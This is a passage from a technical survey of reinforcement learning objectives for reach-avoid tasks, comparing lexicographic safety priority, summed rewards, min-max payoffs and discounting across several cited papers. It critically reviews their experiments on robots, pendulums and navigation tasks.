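Strict priority for safety satisfies independence but, as Knox and colleagues' argument showed, violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Hausner proved in the 1950s. By that theorem, preferences that satisfy the other three standard axioms can be represented by expected utilities that are lists of numbers, compared lexicographically. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, a single number is enough.

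Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events and study the case where one unsafe outcome is infinitely bad. Any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. If preferences between safe outcomes are continuous and past events don't affect preferences about the future, two numbers are enough to rank the agent's options. The first is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The second is the expected sum of ordinary rewards, counting only runs that stay safe. The agent compares the second numbers only if the first ones are equal.

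The designer must still choose which outcome is infinitely bad. If it is a collision, a vehicle facing a corridor with a 5% collision risk will stay parked forever, because parking has no risk and no gain in the second number can offset a higher one. If it is any failure to deliver, including a missed deadline, the vehicle sets off, because it then succeeds in 95% of runs. Only treating every failure to deliver as infinitely bad gives priority to the reach-avoid probability.

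With this approach, as with ordinary rewards, a finite environment always has a policy that chooses one fixed action in each state and is optimal from every starting state. With a collision limit, the best policy may have to randomize, and it may depend on the starting state. However, the proof by Shakerinava and colleagues assumes a discount factor below 1 on both numbers. An exact collision probability is undiscounted, so the difficulties of learning without a discount remain.

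They also compare strict priority with a penalty and a constraint in a path-planning example, where an agent has to get past an unsafe region to reach a target. With the penalty, or with a constraint that allows some exposure, the agent takes a short path through the region. It goes around the region with strict priority or a constraint that allows no exposure.

### Should a designer refuse every trade?

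Strict priority, which can't be written as a single reward, is not always a good preference. It can require a very long detour to remove a tiny risk, as in Freire and Delgado's river example. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

Strict priority also works poorly in a learning agent, because speed matters only when two policies have exactly the same risk, and estimated risks almost never match. To reliably tell a risk of 1.0% from one of 1.1%, an agent would need on the order of 100,000 trial runs of each route. With fewer runs, estimation error would often lead it to choose the slower route. One of the earlier algorithms that Shakerinava and colleagues cite therefore allows some slack in each objective, so that the next one can affect the choice without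 an exact tie. This is close to a threshold, and a designer who says that safety comes first may in fact want a threshold at a very low risk.

Strict priority is easier to defend when a completely safe option exists and is only slightly worse in other respects, as with the long route to the dock. Shakerinava and colleagues also suggest strict priority for guardrails that nobody wants an AI system to weigh against its other objectives, such as staying inside a restricted test environment.

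The objection from the river example applies equally to maximizing the reach-avoid probability, which also requires the long walk to the bridge. But that version satisfies continuity and has an exact Markov reward, because it values fast and slow successes equally. A single reward is impossible only when the designer cares about time but refuses to give up any safety for it. So whether a reward can express a preference is a separate question from whether the preference is sensible.

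The table compares the four versions of the task. It assumes that the state shows whether a collision has occurred.

| Version of the task | What a single Markov reward can do | What expresses the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed success, with no chance involved | Make a successful policy optimal wherever one exists, even with discounting | The exact undiscounted reward or the min-max payoff |
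| Highest reach-avoid probability | Rank every policy correctly in every environment, if there is no discount | The exact undiscounted reward |
| Threshold on success or limit on collisions, then lowest cost | Rank acceptable policies above unacceptable ones, but not also by cost | Two separate sums, one with a limit; the policy may have to randomize or carry a multiplier in its state |
| Success first, then lowest cost | Make the right policy optimal in a known finite environment, if cost has a small enough weight | Two separate sums, compared in order of priority |

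## Experiments comparing summed rewards with reach-avoid objectives

An agent that learns from a summed reward can fail at a reach-avoid task because the policy with the highest return is the wrong one, or because the agent never finds that policy. The theorems above concern only the first reason. Training experiments do not separate the two reasons, and most also change the discount factor, the amount of feedback or the learning algorithm along with the objective.

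### A point moving among obstacles

Hsu and colleagues ran a comparison that later work builds on, using their example of a point that drifts upward past three obstacles toward a target box. In both versions, a neural network learned to estimate the value of each action. One version minimized a discounted sum of costs, with −1 for each step into the target, ρ for each step into a forbidden region and 0 otherwise. The other minimized the min-max payoff. The researchers repeated the training 50 times and tested each agent from 1,281 starting positions.

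With ρ = 0.1, the agents that minimized the sum learned much more slowly than the reach-avoid agents. With ρ = 1, they did fairly well, but their final success rate was lower than that of the reach-avoid agents and their paths often passed close to the obstacles. The reach-avoid agents kept farther away because their payoff depends on clearance. The extra distance may be useful, although "not b until g" doesn't require it.

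In this test, a run ended only when the point hit the outer boundary. At ρ = 0.1 and before discounting, one step in the target offset ten steps inside an obstacle, so passing through obstacles could yield a higher sum than avoiding them. The objective itself caused this problem, as in other setups where runs continue after a collision.

Hsu and colleagues then built an environment with two thin obstacles and compared two rules for ending a training run. When runs ended only at the outer boundary, the agents that minimized the sum succeeded only when they started near the target. When runs also ended at an obstacle, these agents succeeded from more positions, especially at the sides, but still hit the obstacles if they started below them. The reach-avoid agents acted correctly almost everywhere except near the upper edge of the reach-avoid set.

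Hsu and colleagues conclude that sums are only proxies, while the reach-avoid objective encodes the task exactly and so carries over better to new environments. The results under the second rule are weak evidence for this. The environment is deterministic, so once a collision ends the run, a success normally has a lower total cost than a collision from the same start. The policy with the lowest total cost should therefore steer around the obstacles, and the agents probably didn't find it. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, that the value changes abruptly at the top of the obstacles, which makes it hard for information about the target to spread to the region below.

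The discount factor may have made this worse. The summed-reward version used γ = 0.95, so a target 60 steps away counted for less than 5% of its full value, while the reach-avoid version used γ = 0.9999. The reach-avoid version also received distances to the target and the obstacles on every step, whereas the summed-reward version received a reward of 0 on nearly every step.

A fairer test would end every run at a collision and use γ = 0.9999 for both objectives. It would train agents on each objective with and without distances. The reach-avoid version without distances would use margins of only +1 and −1, and the summed reward with distances would include a shaping term that leaves the best policy unchanged. If the reach-avoid agents still did better with the same kind of feedback, the min-max update would be the likely reason.

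### A discounted update that errs on the side of failure

The reach-avoid version also needs a discount for its convergence proof, but its discount has a different effect. Hsu and colleagues take a weighted average of the payoff for stopping immediately (weight 1 − γ) and the result of the undiscounted reach-avoid equation (weight γ).

The average makes the update a contraction. If two estimates of the next state's value differ, taking a maximum or minimum with the same third number can't increase the difference, and the weight γ then shrinks it. Hsu and colleagues use this to prove that the table-based version of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error, converges to the correct discounted values.

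The average also explains why the error is conservative. The undiscounted payoff is based on the best moment of the whole run, so stopping immediately can't improve on it. Mixing in the payoff for stopping can therefore only raise the value, and a higher value makes a state look worse than it is.

We can see the size of the effect in the earlier run in which the warehouse vehicle clears a shelf by 10 centimeters on step 2 and reaches the dock on step 4. Negative values mean success.

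| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with γ = 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Value with γ = 0.99 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| Value with γ = 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.06 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

With γ = 0.9, the equation classifies the first three states as failures, although the vehicle succeeds from all of them. Raising γ can only add states to the set classified as successful, and under mild conditions this set approaches the true one as γ approaches 1. Hsu and colleagues found that training was extremely slow if γ started too high, so in several experiments they started at 0.8 and halved the gap between γ and 1 at regular intervals.

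The guarantee covers the exact solution of the equation, but not a neural network's estimate of it. Hsu and colleagues checked the networks by running the learned policy from many states and comparing the outcome with the prediction:

| Task | False success rate | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car that can turn sharply | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns less sharply | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar Lander | 20% | 4% |
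| Two cars, one trying to catch the other | 23.3% | 6.7% |

In a false success, the network predicts that the agent will reach the target safely, but the policy fails. These are the dangerous errors, and the theory rules them out when the values are exact. False successes were five times as common as false failures in Lunar Lander, a standard benchmark in which a spacecraft must reach a target area without hitting the ground or the edges of the screen.

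The remedy is to simulate the learned policy from the current state and use the outcome instead of the network's prediction. If the simulator is accurate, this eliminates false successes. With this check, the false failure rates for the two single-car tasks were 4.8% and 2.5%. The same check can also shield another controller. Before each action, the software simulates the reach-avoid policy taking over afterwards, and it blocks the action if that policy would fail. An engineer could also apply this check to a policy trained on a summed reward, so it doesn't favor either objective.

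Simulating the chase with the pursuing car's learned policy can miss actions that would stop the other car. Hsu and colleagues searched through 59,049 action sequences for the pursuing car, including many that its policy would not have chosen. In 33% of the sampled states where simulation had predicted that the other car would escape and reach the target, the search found a sequence that prevented this.

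### A cost budget in the state

So and colleagues study the version of the task in which the agent must succeed at the lowest cost, in environments without chance. Their method, RC-PPO, adds two numbers to the state. One is a collision flag y, which works like the bit m described earlier but changes from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. The other is a budget z, which falls by the cost of each step. The new target margin is

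$$\hat\ell(s,y,z) = \max\{\ell(s),\ C\,y,\ -z\}$$

where ℓ is the original target margin and C is any positive constant. This is zero or negative only if the agent is at the goal, has never collided and hasn't overspent. Avoiding the forbidden region has become part of reaching the goal.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle needs at least 10 units of charge to reach the dock safely. With a budget of 12 units it can arrive with 2 left, but with 9 it can't succeed. The smallest budget that allows success is therefore the least energy the task requires. RC-PPO first trains one policy on many random budgets, then searches for the smallest budget at which its value network predicts success, so the designer doesn't have to choose a weight for energy.

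In the Pendulum test, a weak motor has to swing a pendulum upright while using little energy. The task has no forbidden region, so it tests the trade-off between reaching a goal and saving energy, but doesn't test safety. The fixed-weight methods received a bonus of 20 at the goal and a penalty for energy use, multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or 10. SAC stands for soft actor-critic, and RESPO is a method that adjusts its weights during training.

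| Method | Reach rate | Energy cost | Energy cost with strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 1.00 | 35.3 | 132.9 |
| RESPO | 1.00 | 92.0 | 179.2 |
| PPO, weight 0.1 | 1.00 | 97.7 | 150.2 |
| SAC, weight 0.1 | 1.00 | 156.3 | 270.5 |
| PPO, weight 10 | 0.31 | not listed | not listed |
| SAC, weight 10 | 0.21 | not listed | not listed |

RC-PPO learned to swing the pendulum back and forth for longer, which takes much less energy. Without noise, its cost was 64% below that of PPO with the low weight. With strong noise in the motor commands, the difference fell to 12%, and the theory behind RC-PPO doesn't cover noise.

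Reach rates at weight 10 are low because the weight was far too high. Even RC-PPO's solution would lose more than 350 points for energy, so if the agent receives the bonus of 20 only once, its best choice is to leave the pendulum hanging. PPO's high energy use at weight 0.1 is harder to explain. Reducing energy use from 97.7 to 35.3 would gain about 6 points before discounting. But with γ = 0.99, arriving on step 100 instead of step 50 would reduce the value of the bonus by nearly 5 points, so discounting could cancel most of the gain from a slower swing that uses less energy.

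So and colleagues also checked whether better weights would help PPO. They searched a grid of 75 combinations: five goal bonuses from 2 to 20,000, five penalties from 1 to 10,000 for being outside the goal, and three energy weights from 0.1 to 10. RC-PPO achieved a better combination of reach rate and cost than PPO did with any of them.

This is good evidence against those 75 rewards, but the search left out two important cases. The second penalty applied to each step, not to collisions, and was never zero, so every reward in the grid favored speed. The search also kept the discount factor fixed, and discounting makes a large bonus act as another penalty for delay. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 20,000, one step of delay can reduce the return by up to 200 points, while saving a unit of energy adds at most 10. Repeating the search with no step penalty and γ much closer to 1 would show whether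 the problem was summing rewards or only these settings.

### Two starting points and no correct weight

To show that tuning can't solve the problem in general, So and colleagues give a small example. The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and chooses left or right once.

| Start | Action | Result | Cost | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | reaches a goal | 10 | 10 |
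| A | right | reaches another goal | 20 | 20 |
| B | left | reaches a third goal | 30 | 20 |
| B | right | reaches no goal | 0 | 0 |

The agent should go left from both states, because this always reaches a goal at the lowest cost. Now let it maximize the bonus minus w times the cost. It goes left from A if

$$10 - 10w > 20 - 20w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 1$$

and left from B if

$$20 - 30w > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

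No weight satisfies both conditions. Maximizing the bonus under a cap on average cost doesn't work either. If the cap is 20, the cost of the correct policy, the agent does better by always going right from A and going left from B two-thirds of the time. Its average bonus is then about 16.7, compared with 15 for the correct policy. (So and colleagues print 23.33 for the first figure, but their conclusion is the same.)

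But the weights fail only because the goal that takes the least energy to reach has half the bonus of the others, even though all three goals are equally good in the task. With a bonus of 20 at every goal, the agent goes left from A if 20 − 10w > 20 − 20w, which holds for every positive w. The condition for B is unchanged, so any weight between 0 and 2/3 produces the correct policy. A cap of 20 also works, although a looser cap would allow the agent to waste energy from A.

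So and colleagues acknowledge that a different reward could recover the correct policy, but argue that constructing it requires already knowing that policy. With equal bonuses, and without chance or discounting, the designer needs to know only an upper limit on the cost of a necessary success. Any positive w smaller than the bonus divided by that limit then works. Here the bonus is 20 and the limit is 30, so w must be below 2/3. If the designer can't estimate the limit, w may have to be so small that differences in cost barely affect the agent's behavior. RC-PPO avoids this problem by finding a separate budget for each starting state.

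The example is more convincing as a description of discounting. Suppose all three goals have a bonus of 20, but the lower-cost route from A takes 69 steps longer than the higher-cost one. With γ = 0.99, the bonus on the lower-cost route is then worth half as much as the bonus on the other, as in the table. A designer who gives every goal the same bonus can therefore end up with unequal bonuses after discounting, and the lowest-cost route is often slow, as it was for the pendulum.

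### Correcting for the discount

Discounting also shrinks the values from which Pan and colleagues estimate the probability of success. As mentioned earlier, they correct for this by dividing by the average of γ^T over successful runs:

$$\varphi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^{T} \mid \text{success}], \qquad \hat P(\text{success}) = \frac{-V(s)}{M\,\varphi(s)}$$

V is the learned value and M is the size of the margin in the goal region. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of runs, with half of the successes on step 100 and half on step 300. With γ = 0.99, φ is about 0.21 and −V/M is about 0.17. Dividing −V/M by φ gives 0.8, the success rate.

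A separate network learns φ from successful runs only. If a run succeeds on step T, the network receives γ^(T−t) as the target for the state on each earlier step t. Dividing by the exact φ gives the exact reach-avoid probability when values are based only on 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, but the formula is approximate for the richer margins that Pan and colleagues prefer. Dividing by a small φ also magnifies errors. If φ is 0.05, an error of 0.01 in −V/M changes the estimated probability by 20 percentage points.

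Another approach is to choose a discount that never changes the sign of the value. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) do this for continuous-time systems in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. They multiply the target margin at each moment by a factor that shrinks with time, then take the minimum over the run. Like Tabbara and colleagues' discount, this preserves the signs of the margins, so the starting value is still negative if the agent can reach the target. If we ignore the shelf in the earlier example and use γ = 0.9, the vehicle's starting value is −0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ −0.33. The averaging update gives 0.41, which wrongly indicates failure.

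El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their update is a contraction whose only solution is the intended value. They develop the theory for reaching a target and note that it works the same way for avoidance alone. Combining the two tasks requires a further step, which Tabbara and colleagues provide in discrete time using discounted margins. In numerical experiments, the learned values closely matched those from Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which solve the underlying equation directly.

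This makes the values more accurate, but it doesn't show that the agents succeed more often than agents trained on a sum. The margins also still shrink. With no time limit, a state that can't reach the target has a value of 0, because its positive margins shrink too. With γ = 0.99, a state 300 steps from a target with a margin of −0.5 has a value of about −0.02, which a network has to distinguish from 0. Repeating the point experiment and changing only the type of discount would show how much the preserved sign helps in practice.

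### Lower costs on noisy robots

Pan and colleagues use their corrected estimates to decide in which states the agent should try to reduce cost and in which it should only improve its chance of success. If the updates for cost and success conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks and added 10% random noise to the actions in two of them, Safety Hopper and Safety HalfCheetah. They compared it with RC-PPO, which received twice as much training in the main comparison, and with PPO with a fixed weight of 0.1. On Pendulum, the new method and RC-PPO had similar costs and success rates. The table gives the average cost over all runs for the other four tasks.

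| Task | Pan and colleagues | RC-PPO | PPO with fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 61.5 | 108.3 | 236.2 |
| FixedWing | 36.8 | 56.7 | 202.6 |
| Safety Hopper | 43.2 | 65.2 | 106.5 |
| Safety HalfCheetah | 42.7 | 71.5 | 121.9 |

With equal training, the new method also succeeded more often than RC-PPO. On PointGoal it succeeded in 78.5% of runs, compared with 62.3% for RC-PPO, and on FixedWing in 88.7%, compared with 74.0%. Two other methods had costs almost as low as the new method's, partly because their agents often stayed in a safe place and never finished the task.

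Several differences besides the objective could explain these results. The new method used γ = 0.999 and the other methods used 0.99, although Pan and colleagues report that the other methods did much worse at 0.999. Pan and colleagues also set the cost limit for the constrained methods to the average lowest cost that their own method had achieved. An agent that has to meet that limit before it has learned the task may well learn to stay where it is.

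Denser feedback accounts for part of the gain. The method succeeded much less often than RC-PPO on both PointGoal and FixedWing when it used the 0/1 signal described earlier instead of the varying margins. The baselines received distance-based shaping, so the natural next test is to add the same shaping to the 0/1 signal and change nothing else. If that restored the success rate, the min-max equation would not be necessary for it.

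The main experiments used a threshold of only 50%, so they don't show that the method can meet a strict safety requirement. On Safety Hopper, thresholds from 10% to 70% produced high success rates at moderate cost. Thresholds of 80% and above raised the cost sharply for little extra success. With a threshold of zero, the agent hardly moved.

### Staying safe after arrival

Ordinary reach-avoid objectives do not count collisions after the agent reaches the goal. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter task in which the agent must reach the goal and never enter the forbidden region, before or after. It also studies tasks with two goals that the agent may visit in either order.

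They prove that, without randomness, one can solve the stricter task in two stages. The first stage finds the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The second solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem in which only goal states from that set count. The vehicle then aims for a part of the dock where it can safely stop or leave, and switches to the safe policy once it arrives. With two goals, reaching the first counts only if the agent can still reach the second from there.

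Sharpless and colleagues turned this into a learning algorithm and compared it with ten others in simulations of a fighter jet, two walking robots and a navigation task. It had the highest or second-highest success rate on every task, over 1,000 test runs each. Most of the other methods often achieved one of the two objectives, but few achieved both when the dynamics became complicated.

They also added noise to the speeds of a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah. On the task of reaching the goal while staying safe, the new method beat the next best by 8 to 22 percentage points at noise levels up to moderate. At the highest level, all the methods did equally badly. The comparison plots the maximum over three training runs, which probably makes every method look more reliable than it is. The theory doesn't cover noise in the dynamics, because the average of a minimum or maximum isn't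 the same as the minimum or maximum of averages.

The objective explains some of this advantage. Several of the rival methods were designed for ordinary reach or reach-avoid tasks, so they weren't designed to account for what happens after arrival. But the new algorithm also trains extra networks for the separate stages and starts their practice runs in states that the main agent has visited. A rival based on temporal logic also splits the task into parts. On the two-goal task it reached its peak sooner, but in three of the four noise settings its best success rate was about half the new algorithm's. This suggests that splitting the task isn't enough alone. To isolate the objective's effect, one could keep the extra networks and practice runs but train each stage on a discounted sum of goal bonuses and collision penalties.

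### Learning without rewards

Li and Zitnik train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, without a summed reward or a min-max payoff. Their model, RADT, learns from recordings of an agent that moved at random. The software labels the last state of each recording as the goal and makes two copies of the recording. One copy gets the label "success" and a region to avoid that the agent did not enter. The other gets the label "failure" and a region to avoid that the agent entered. The model learns to predict the agent's actions from the goal, the regions and the label. At test time, the user specifies a new goal and new regions and always supplies the label "success".

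In one test, a robot arm had to reach a point while avoiding a box that the arm could pass through. Li and Zitnik trained RADT on boxes up to 0.16 units wide. They trained AM-Lag, the strongest competing method, with a cost for entering the box and retrained it for every new width.

| Box width | RADT: time in box | RADT: reaches goal | AM-Lag: time in box | AM-Lag: reaches goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
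| 0.16 | 4.9% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 95.0% |
| 0.20 | 16.4% | 98.3% | 25.5% | 95.5% |
| 0.24 | 40.9% | 100% | 45.7% | 96.4% |

RADT did better on the larger boxes without retraining, and it also handled more obstacles than were present in its training. In a maze with seven regions to avoid, it spent as little time inside them as a retrained AM-Lag and reached the goal more often.

We can learn little about reach-avoid probability from these results, because Li and Zitnik score arrival and avoidance separately. An average of 4.9% of the time in the box could mean that nearly every run enters it briefly or that a few runs stay there for a long time. At a width of 0.24, the arm spends about two-fifths of its time in the region it is supposed to avoid, but its recorded success rate is 100%.

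The experiments also can't show whether removing the reward helped, because RADT differs from the methods it was compared with in its network, its relabeled data and the way it receives the regions. Its performance dropped when Li and Zitnik removed parts of the relabeling and the prompt. A direct test would train the same transformer on the same recordings, but replace the success label with each recording's total reward, and measure the share of runs that reach the goal without ever entering the box.
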